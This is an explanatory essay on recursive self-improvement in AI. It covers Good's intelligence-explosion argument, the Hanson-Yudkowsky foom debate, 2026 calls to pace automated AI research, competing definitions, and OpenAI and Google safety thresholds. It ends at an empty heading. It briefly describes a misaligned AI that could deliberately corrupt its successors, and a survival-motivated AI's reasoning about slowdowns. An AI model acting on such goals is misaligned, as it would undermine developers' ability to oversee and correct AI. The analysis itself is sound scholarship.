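# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what counts, when it runs away, and whether it needs a single dominant system

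## Where the idea came from and what is disputed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which improving an AI system increases the capacity to improve AI further. Each system helps people build a better successor, or builds it without them. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this loop would run away. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which the loop rapidly increases AI capability. Others expect the gains to shrink from round to round, or to spread so widely that no single project gets far ahead. For decades no machine could do AI research, and the debate relied on definitions and historical analogies. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the daily work at the companies that build them.

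### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. Good had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and had spoken of an "explosion" in machine design as early as 1959. Much of the 1965 paper concerns the brain, because Good thought that designing such a machine called for a better understanding of human thought. The argument about self-improvement takes only a few lines, which expand into these steps:

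1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the same reasoning would apply to them.
5. So intelligence would climb from generation to generation in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

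Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault if one accepts the definition. The problem is the move from step 4 to step 5. Good compared each designer with its predecessor but not with the difficulty of the task. A later designer has more skill, but the easy improvements have already been made, and the next one may be harder to find. Good's conclusion therefore depends on an unstated premise that a better designer finds the next improvement at least as easy to make as its predecessor found the last. If difficulty grows faster than skill, machines could keep improving machines for a very long time without an explosion.

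The philosopher David Chalmers raised the same issue in *The Singularity* (2010). He identified the most crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would never stop, but even compounded forever they would leave the system only about 21% more intelligent than it was at the start. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made a related point about logic. If people can, given enough time, build a machine that equals them, that machine could then build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either machine would improve without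 limit.

Chalmers also argued that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It works for any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, if good programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that one. A reported leap in AI coding, for example, may or may not come with more skill at choosing which problem to work on.

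Good's idea is often discussed alongside a separate one about speed alone, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. The two are distinct because machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, and vice versa. Suppose that AI systems of human ability design computer chips, and that doubling a chip's speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, as Chalmers acknowledged, but speed might still increase greatly before reaching any physical limit.

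### Seed AI

Good started from a machine that already outclassed every human, but the loop can start from a weaker one. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who had co-founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "seed AI", a program that may be well below human level overall but is designed to understand and rewrite its own workings. Each rewrite makes it better at rewriting. The builders write only the first version, and the program then improves itself to human level and beyond.

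Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement differed in kind from the way people improve, because a seed AI could change the system that makes its discoveries. People learn, practise and pass on discoveries, some of which make others easier, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that a seed AI would go "critical" between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed forecasts. No seed AI did so in that period. Chalmers reports that Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine was 2000. The missed dates show that the mechanism alone is little help in predicting when self-improvement will take off. They don't refute the mechanism, because nobody had yet built it.

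### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for a takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) that is very fast relative to the society around it.

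Yudkowsky expected that one AI, or one small project, could improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world would have no time to catch up. The goals of that first system would then matter more than almost anything else. Hanson expected progress to come from many contributors. He thought growth might speed up greatly, as it had with farming and industry, but knowledge would leak, firms would trade with and copy one another, and the gains would spread.

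Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff improve the tools they use for improving tools. The company keeps its best results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He granted that tools help improve other tools in cycles that contribute to growth, but said these bursts usually run out fast. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's computing laboratory, which publicly demonstrated the mouse in 1968 but did not take over any industry. Hanson asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AI minds doing the same thing would be any more plausible. Yudkowsky answered that such a project would have to be an innovation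 on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that if it was, an impact of that size should not be surprising.

The two agreed on more than the book's title suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. For instance, a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaked information and shared standards narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. He focused mostly on recursivity. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build on their earlier wins any more than human teams with tools do.

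Neither man denied that improvements can feed on themselves. They disagreed about how fast the process would go and how much of it would happen in one place, and the two questions are connected. If one project is four weeks ahead of another on the same path, it is about 5% more capable when capability doubles every year and sixteen times as capable when it doubles every week. Fast enough growth therefore turns a negligible lead into an overwhelming one, unless the follower can copy the leader's work in days, which is why Hanson cared so much about leaks.

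### How people build an AI model

The AI models of 2026 are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and don't much resemble a program that edits its own source code. In training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess about the next word with the real one, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the guess would have been better. It repeats this an immense number of times. Collecting and cleaning the text is a big job, much harder than copying websites, according to the introductory guide *Understanding AI*. Developers then usually train the model further on practice tasks that a computer can set and mark, such as programming problems.

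Computing power limits how much training a company can do. Algorithms, meaning the model's design and the procedure for adjusting it, determine how much ability a model gains from each unit of computing power. Researchers find better algorithms mostly by experiment. They train one small model with a change and another without it, compare the two, and try the promising changes at larger scale. Only a few are used in the next big training run. The experiments also need computing power, often from the same chips that the company wants for training and for serving customers.

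*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed workshop of company researchers, officials and forecasters, divides the human part of this work roughly in two. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, look for bugs, improve efficiency and build datasets. In July 2025, when the workshop was held, AI was most useful for the engineering. One successful researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. By 30 November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a wider range of uses. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas.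 People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

AI helps with some inputs to AI progress more than others. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argued that AI speeds up the research work but does not by itself give a company more chips or data. This is right about chips, at least in the short run, but too strict about data, since one company employee at the 2025 workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models.

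The research part is so important because AI labour is easy to copy. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.

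### Why the question became practical in 2026

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, and some of their leaders had begun asking for a way to slow down. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories turned to a government because, they argued, competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's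 chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The same month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

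These people see evidence that outsiders don't, so their alarm deserves some weight, but they also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The signers of the July statement were careful to write only that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

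Experts outside the companies also disagree. Those at the 2025 workshop who held strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same data differently.

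### Three questions to keep apart

Anyone judging a claim about RSI has to ask whether the case counts, whether it accelerates, and whether it concentrates power.

Whether current AI research counts as RSI depends partly on the definition. Amodei says that RSI has started, while AISI notes that people often reserve the term for research with no human intervention, which no company has reached. Whether RSI accelerates depends on the premise missing from Good's argument. If each improvement were enough harder to find than the last, a company could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress hold steady or slow down. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether RSI concentrates power, and fast progress doesn't settle that question. Ten companies could speed up together without any of them pulling ahead, and one company could come to dominate without RSI because it owned most of the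 chips.

Amodei's September essay touches on all three questions in a few lines. He wrote that AI is helping to build AI, that progress is much faster as a result, and that this is happening "across the industry". Even if the first two claims are true, it remains an open question whether the speed-up will sustain itself. The third, if true, is evidence against the idea of a lone project leaving everyone else behind, at least so far.

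## Deciding whether a case counts as recursive self-improvement

In May 2026, Anthropic's research institute reported signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research, "a process known as recursive self-improvement", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. By that standard, Anthropic wrote, "we are not there yet". The same research therefore counts as RSI under the May wording but not under the stricter June definition.

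Anyone judging a claim about RSI therefore has to find out which meaning the speaker intends. The main meanings differ in what has to change, and how much of the work AI has to do, for a case to count.

### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky used the term most narrowly. In the 2008 debate he sorted everything that goes into solving a problem into five levels, starting with the deepest:

1. **Metacognitive:** the process that builds the mind. For people this is natural selection, and for an AI it is at first the programmers.
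2. **Cognitive:** the workings of the mind itself, such as the brain circuits that store memories without their owner knowing how.
3. **Metaknowledge:** knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
4. **Knowledge:** for example, how gravity works.
5. **Object level:** a particular task, such as building a bridge.

A bridge depends on all five levels. Natural selection shaped brains, people used those brains to work out how to do science, scientists learned about gravity, and engineers used that knowledge to build the bridge. A change at a deep level affects everything that depends on it. Changes at the later levels have had very little effect on the first two. For example, better farms fed more scientists but didn't change their brains.

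Yudkowsky then imagined giving two jobs to an AI more sophisticated than any that existed. The first is to write a chess program. The AI does this with what it already knows, and its mind is the same afterwards. The second is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and approach its next task with a better memory. The object-level task is then also a metacognitive one, because the AI's ordinary work now includes designing the AI. Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for cases where the two levels merge in this way.

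His definition excludes farming, writing, science and the computer, all of which helped people think without changing how brains work. He thought people underrated the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves and have to look at a chimpanzee to see it vary. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, yet chimpanzees can't be taught to do science. If modest changes to a brain can matter that much, an AI that could change its own equivalent of a brain might gain far more than people have gained from better tools.

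Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should be called recursive. Many important innovations, he argued, had let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept as it was, and each had made other kinds of growth easier. Yudkowsky replied that supporting more inventors through agriculture differs from rewriting one's own source code, and that people have to admit this before they can argue about whether the two would turn out alike. Hanson answered that any new thing can be described as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, and that the choice should depend on which description captures the features that drive growth.

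Hanson also doubted that improving a mind's design was the best way to make gains. He found it plausible that, as the AI researcher Douglas Lenat believed, AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If so, an AI that redesigned itself would still have to acquire a great deal of knowledge, and the cognitive level would no longer be special.

Later experience partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes the gains in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of ability requires) largely to many small changes that add up, and less to a few breakthroughs. That is closer to the gradual accumulation Hanson expected. But many of those changes alter how a model learns or processes information, which is the level Yudkowsky cared about. A modern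 model's knowledge and ways of thinking are also hard to separate, because they are stored in the same parameters and training adjusts them together.

Yudkowsky was right that rewriting a mind differs from giving it a better tool, though, as Hanson argued, this difference doesn't establish how fast the result will grow. The definition is hard to apply today because current models rarely edit themselves. If a model finds a better training algorithm, the next model benefits from it. Whether Yudkowsky's two levels have then merged depends on whether the next model counts as the same AI.

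### Improving the ability to improve

A wider definition drops the requirement that a program edit its own mind. For Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, RSI means that a system improves its capacity to improve itself, as well as its performance. They adopt a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

- **Self-modification:** the system changes its code without necessarily getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do.
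- **Weak RSI:** the system gets better within a fixed procedure, with diminishing returns. An example is a program that searches for better neural-network designs but always searches in the same way.
- **Strong RSI:** the procedure for finding improvements itself improves, so that gains might feed on one another without a fixed limit.

Zhang and colleagues put almost every current self-improving language model in the weak class and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong class.

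The scale is useful because it separates improving at a task from improving the process that finds improvements. However, its definitions include forecasts about whether gains will continue. A fixed procedure can keep producing gains for a long time if there is a lot to find, and a procedure that improves itself can still stall, as EURISKO did in the 1980s after revising some of its own rules for finding rules. The verdict on current systems also depends on treating the model, or the model and the software around it, as the whole system. If the "procedure for finding improvements" is a company's research operation, AI-written tools have already changed it.

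### Full automation

Anthropic's June definition matches the strict usage that AISI describes, in which AI does the research without people. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who wrote the June essay with Marina Favaro, proposed a test in which someone tells the system "Make a better version of yourself" and it does so completely autonomously. Axios reported that Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

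This definition is easy to understand, and it excludes everything companies were known to be doing in 2026. Awkwardly, it also excludes any case in which people keep one essential decision and AI does all the rest. Anthropic describes such a future, in which AI does most of the development while people still set research directions and judge results. It suggests that a company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government that waited for "full RSI" before paying attention would miss such a change.

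Whether AI research is fully automated is also a separate question from whether it is speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conditions that the term often conflates. AI research is *automatable* when AI can independently make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. It is *automated* when companies hand the work over to AI, which regulation or slow adoption might delay. It *accelerates* only if each advance contributes enough to the next. A company could meet the first two conditions without the third, or speed up its research a great deal while still relying on human researchers.

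### "Easy", "hard" and inclusive senses

A question on the online forum LessWrong, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, names two strict senses of the term. In "easy" RSI, AI systems replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In "hard" RSI, an AI changes its own architecture so that it needs less computing power or data but keeps exactly the same memories and goals. For instance, a model might replace one of the main components of its network with a different kind without losing anything it had learned. The questioner calls this example completely unrealistic and suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

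One person who replied saw a continuum instead of two kinds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes most of the code for its own improvements, which some people call an early, partial form of RSI. The same commenter asked how far out of the loop humans have to be before this fully counts as RSI. The easy and hard senses don't settle that question, because both apply only to a loop that already runs without humans.

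In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) avoids the problem by defining recursive self-improvement very broadly. He includes cases in which people still do almost all of the work and cases in which AI does all of it. The AI may improve its own files or build an entirely new system. The gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by a fixed factor, or soon fizzle out.

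Ord's sense lets people discuss the whole range without first agreeing on a forecast, but it also makes "RSI has begun" nearly uninformative. His examples of AI helping with AI research include a 2016 system that found better procedures for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that makes up most of the work in training. In this sense, Amodei was right to say in 2026 that RSI had started, but the same claim would have been true a decade earlier.

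Other recent accounts are similarly broad. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, list several ways AI takes part in its own improvement: models revise their own answers, adapt the software around them while in use, train on data they generated, and increasingly conduct AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up research, which makes it possible to run more AI systems that are faster and more capable, and these speed up research further. They think the effect would probably be largest if AI did all the research, but that the loop could take other forms, such as AI selecting or creating training data for the next model, which they consider plausibly under way already.

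AI-written code belongs in the same loop when it makes models cheaper to train or run. AI systems have already helped to optimise circuits in production chips. Large groups of cooperating AI agents are a less clear case. Genewein and colleagues treat them as a separate path to superhuman ability that could run alongside recursive improvement. The separation makes sense because, although a thousand agents may solve a problem that defeats one, this shows only that a bigger team can do more. The group counts as RSI if it finds a better way to organise its members or train the next ones, and then uses it.

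In its widest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as when people use computers to design computers or steel tools to make better steel. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, and they find uses of the term so inconsistent that they set it aside in their analysis. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires a loop elasticity above 1. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

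This helps anyone who wants to measure something, but it leaves out a lot. A loop that made AI progress three times as fast and then stopped accelerating would not be self-sustaining, yet it would give everyone else a third of the time to prepare. It is better to keep both terms. RSI can mean a process in which improvements to an AI system raise the capacity to make further improvements to AI, with or without human help. Acceleration is then a separate claim that needs its own evidence. This definition excludes a model that only gets better at unrelated work, such as accounting, and it lets a small loop count as RSI without treating it as the start of an explosion.

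### What the "self" is

None of these definitions settles what has to improve itself, and there are three main candidates.

The first kind of self is the same program before and after the change. Yudkowsky's memory example and hard RSI both involve this kind of self. It is a demanding standard because an AI needs a usable description of itself to redesign itself. For complete self-modification, Zhang and colleagues formally require that a system be able to recover and alter an adequate description of its own relevant structure. For a bare language model, that structure includes its parameters, though the model doesn't need a literal copy of every one. They find no evidence that current models have this kind of access to themselves.

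The second candidate is a line of successors, in which an AI trains a new model from scratch. People call the result self-improvement because the new model does the same job or bears the same name. When a LessWrong reader asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor, the reply was that a new version keeps everything the old one had learned and wanted, while a successor starts afresh.

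That difference matters for safety. The questioner argued that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment (an AI ending up with goals its makers did not intend), since the goals stay the same. Easy RSI does carry that danger, the questioner said, so an AI that cared about its own survival might have reason to help people slow down until someone had solved the problem. The claim about hard RSI is too optimistic. An AI whose goals were bad to begin with would still have bad goals, and the questioner takes for granted the hardest part, which is keeping the goals unchanged through a deep redesign. Ord also points out that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

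The third candidate is the whole organisation, including its people, models, computers and working methods. *When AI builds AI*, the workshop report, described research divided in roughly this way among scientists, engineers and AI tools. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in the technologist Eric Drexler's newsletter, rejects the older picture of "a singular intelligence improving itself" and predicts that progress will come from automating one research task after another. The whole organisation fits the practice of 2026 better than the other two candidates. It also makes "self" a loose word, since a company that uses its own products to improve them, like Hanson's UberTool, is hardly new.

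The choice affects where people look for evidence. Someone who has a single program in mind will ask whether the model can change itself, find that it mostly can't, and conclude that RSI is far off. That can be true even if this year's models help the company produce next year's sooner, which is what someone who has the company in mind will look for.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio takes up Chen and colleagues' point that anyone who builds such a loop assumes an automatic signal can stand in for a person's judgement. Such signals are easy to find in programming and mathematics, because a computer can mark the answers, and training then makes whatever produced the correct ones more likely. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real. But it doesn't follow that the models also get better at choosing what to investigate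 or noticing that an approach has failed, tasks for which no automatic marker exists.

As evidence, Salvaggio cites a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design the research, run it and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest. They continued with approaches that had plainly become fruitless and made poor use of feedback.

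Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The agents are copies of the same trained model, so they tend to repeat one another's choices, and without fresh input their output degrades into noise. The comparison suits a loop sealed off from the world, but it is less persuasive about AI companies, where test results, hardware measurements, customers and the researchers themselves all supply outside information. The more lasting part of the criticism is its question about which human judgements an automatic signal has replaced and how good the replacement is. Without an answer, a claim about RSI is hard to assess, whatever the "self" may be.

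### How companies draw the line

Companies that promise to take precautions when AI reaches a certain level of ability need to be able to tell when it has reached that level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve developers that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind word the same concern quite differently in their policies.

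OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place. A model reaches "Critical" if it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

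Either of two signs is enough for OpenAI's Critical level. The first is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The second is a jump between model generations, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed kept up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a jump took about 20 weeks in 2024.

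Either sign could appear without the other. A superhuman research agent might not speed up progress if the company lacked the computing power for its experiments, and people and AI working together might produce a fivefold speed-up without full automation. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before this sign confirmed that it had crossed the threshold.

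The first sign ought to come sooner, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from existing models that already surpass people at narrow tasks. The post also notes that outside bodies helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, while self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. The second complaint is more serious, because vague terms do more harm when the people applying them have a stake in the answer, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has to stop work.

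The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate thresholds for speed and automation. The "acceleration" threshold applies when Google has used a model to accelerate AI development and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. The "automation" threshold applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Neither threshold uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or needs it. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so Google has considerable room to decide when the acceleration threshold has been met.

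Under the cost condition, a model that could replace a research team for fifty times the team's budget would not count, even though the price of running it might fall quickly. A model that meets the condition need not speed anything up at first, since replacing one team with an equally productive one at the same price leaves output unchanged. The danger comes later, when the company runs many more copies.

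In its security recommendations, Google also effectively treats the organisation as the "self" at the acceleration threshold and the model as the "self" at the automation threshold. It recommends its second-highest level of protection against theft for models past the acceleration threshold. One reason it doesn't recommend a higher level is that it expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated into workflows. A thief who took the model alone would get only part of what made Google faster. Google recommends a stricter level for models past the automation threshold, because anyone with such a model and enough computing power might quickly reach much more powerful systems.

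### Four questions to ask of any case

Since people will go on using the term in different ways, it is more useful to describe a case precisely than to argue over the label. Four questions do most of the work:

1. **What changes?** It may be the text a model is working on, its stored notes and skills, its parameters, the software around it, or the methods and equipment for building the next model.
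2. **Does the change last?** The next round has to start from the improved state. If everything resets, there is nothing to build on.
3. **Does it improve the improver?** The gain has to reach whatever makes the next improvement, whether that is a model, a research tool or a whole company.
4. **Who chooses and checks the changes?** Somebody or something has to decide what to try and whether it worked. The answer may be people, an automatic test, or the model's own opinion of its work.

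A case that fails the second or third question is not RSI under any useful definition. The answer to the fourth shows how much of the loop AI has taken over, and therefore whether the case also meets the strict definitions.

**A model that thinks longer on one question** isn't an example of RSI, because it improves its answer but not itself. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some then criticise and revise the answer. This changes the text the model is working from but not its parameters, so the model is no more capable when the next person asks something.

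The improvement from extra thinking also tends to run out quickly when the model judges its own output. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment with Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output. The gains levelled off after a few rounds. In other work they cite, models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising. The classification changes if a company saves the best chains of reasoning and uses them to train the next model, because the extra thinking then contributes to a lasting change.

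When **a model is trained on its own outputs**, its parameters change and the change lasts. Whether the change helps with further improvement depends on what the outputs teach. If the model gets better at solving programming problems, it can produce better solutions for the next round of training, and it may also be more useful to the people who write the training software. Learning only to be more polite doesn't help with either. Most such schemes keep the training procedure fixed, so they are weak RSI at best on Yampolskiy's scale.

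The answer to the fourth question determines whether the model improves at all. When successive models learn from the unfiltered outputs of earlier ones, the range of what they produce narrows and rare material disappears, which researchers call model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a tiny share of such data can stop larger training sets from helping. Training on outputs that have passed a reliable check can improve the model, because the check adds information the model didn't have about which of its attempts were right. A report that an AI "trains on its own data" therefore leaves out the most important fact if it doesn't mention whether the outputs were checked.

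**An AI that writes code for its successor.** By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The code persists, and some of it helps train and test the next Claude, which then takes over writing code. This case passes the first three questions, so it counts as RSI in the inclusive sense. It isn't RSI as Anthropic defines the term, because people still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust. Anthropic regards this kind of judgement as the main thing its current models lack compared with a system that could build its own successor.

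Claude already reviews every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Anthropic tested this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website. So AI both writes and inspects much of the code, while people direct the work and review some of it.

The third question still applies to the 80% figure, because an AI company's codebase contains much besides the tools for making AI. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. An engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Work like this benefits customers, but it may do little to make the next model a better researcher. A company could have AI write all its code and still have only a weak loop, if most of that code served the product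 and the rest did little to make the next model better at building its successor.

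## Checking whether improvements lead to further improvements: the insufficiently recursive objection

The "insufficiently recursive" objection is that a feedback loop exists, but each improvement leads to too little further improvement to keep it going. People have used computers to design better computers for decades, for example, and no computer maker has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. An AI that writes code for its successor may likewise form a feedback loop without dramatic results.

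Yudkowsky introduced the phrase "insufficiently recursive" in 2008 to defend the case for an intelligence explosion. Hanson had pointed to a self-improvement loop that fizzled, and Yudkowsky wanted to explain why AI would be different. But if a loop can fizzle because too little of each gain goes into further improvement, someone also has to show that enough would do so in AI.

### Engelbart's laboratory

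The loop that fizzled was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In a 1962 paper he proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, and he saw that better computer tools would help his own team build even better ones. At the 1968 demonstration, the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought these were ideal conditions for a real UberTool because the most powerful invention of the century had just appeared, Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how its tools could help one another, and a skilled team worked on his plan for years.

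Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson noted that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He thought that even seeing modern software would probably not have helped Engelbart much, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

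Yudkowsky replied, in posts he and Hanson later collected, that a mouse helps with the visible part of intellectual work but doesn't change the thinking. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, he wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". A smarter Engelbart would have designed a better mouse, which would have made him smarter again.

Engelbart argued that modest tools could have large effects, though he said he was not interested in "isolated clever tricks". As Nielsen (2015) explains in slides on the 1962 paper, Engelbart separated people's basic capabilities from the many layers of skill they build on them, so a tiny change in a basic capability can affect all the skills that depend on it. Nielsen's example is Scrivener, a program for writers that keeps research notes apart from the draft, a trivial separation that can change how someone writes a whole book.

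People who value a tool only by the time it saves will miss effects like this. Still, a novelist who uses Scrivener to write better books doesn't improve Scrivener by doing so. The loop continues only if the gain reaches the people who build the tool and helps them with the hard part of building it.

Another problem with Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that he made it forty years later, when the outcome was already known. It is easy to call any loop that fizzled "insufficiently recursive" in hindsight. The phrase is useful as a test only if someone can estimate in advance how much each improvement will contribute to further improvements.

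### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to describe whether improvements lead to further improvements. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split.

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team assembled a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago and withdrew a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. Several times the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, was still below 1. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006 and the count kept climbing. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. If a slightly different arrangement of the same materials had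 given a k of 0.9994, the count would have levelled off again.

For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. Yudkowsky warned that the analogy with neutrons is inexact. Neutrons are all alike, but nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs a new idea. At best, k for AI is an average over very different discoveries, and it can change as the easy ones run out or as the AI gets better at finding hard ones.

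The comparison can also mislead people about speed, because a k slightly above 1 is alarming only if the generations are short. At k = 1.0006, a reaction needs more than 1,100 generations to double. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each generation took about a tenth of a second. If a company released a new model every six months and had the same k, the improvement per generation would take almost 600 years to double. Yudkowsky himself thought that human knowledge had built on itself with k above 1, and that growth took centuries.

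### A compiler that improves itself

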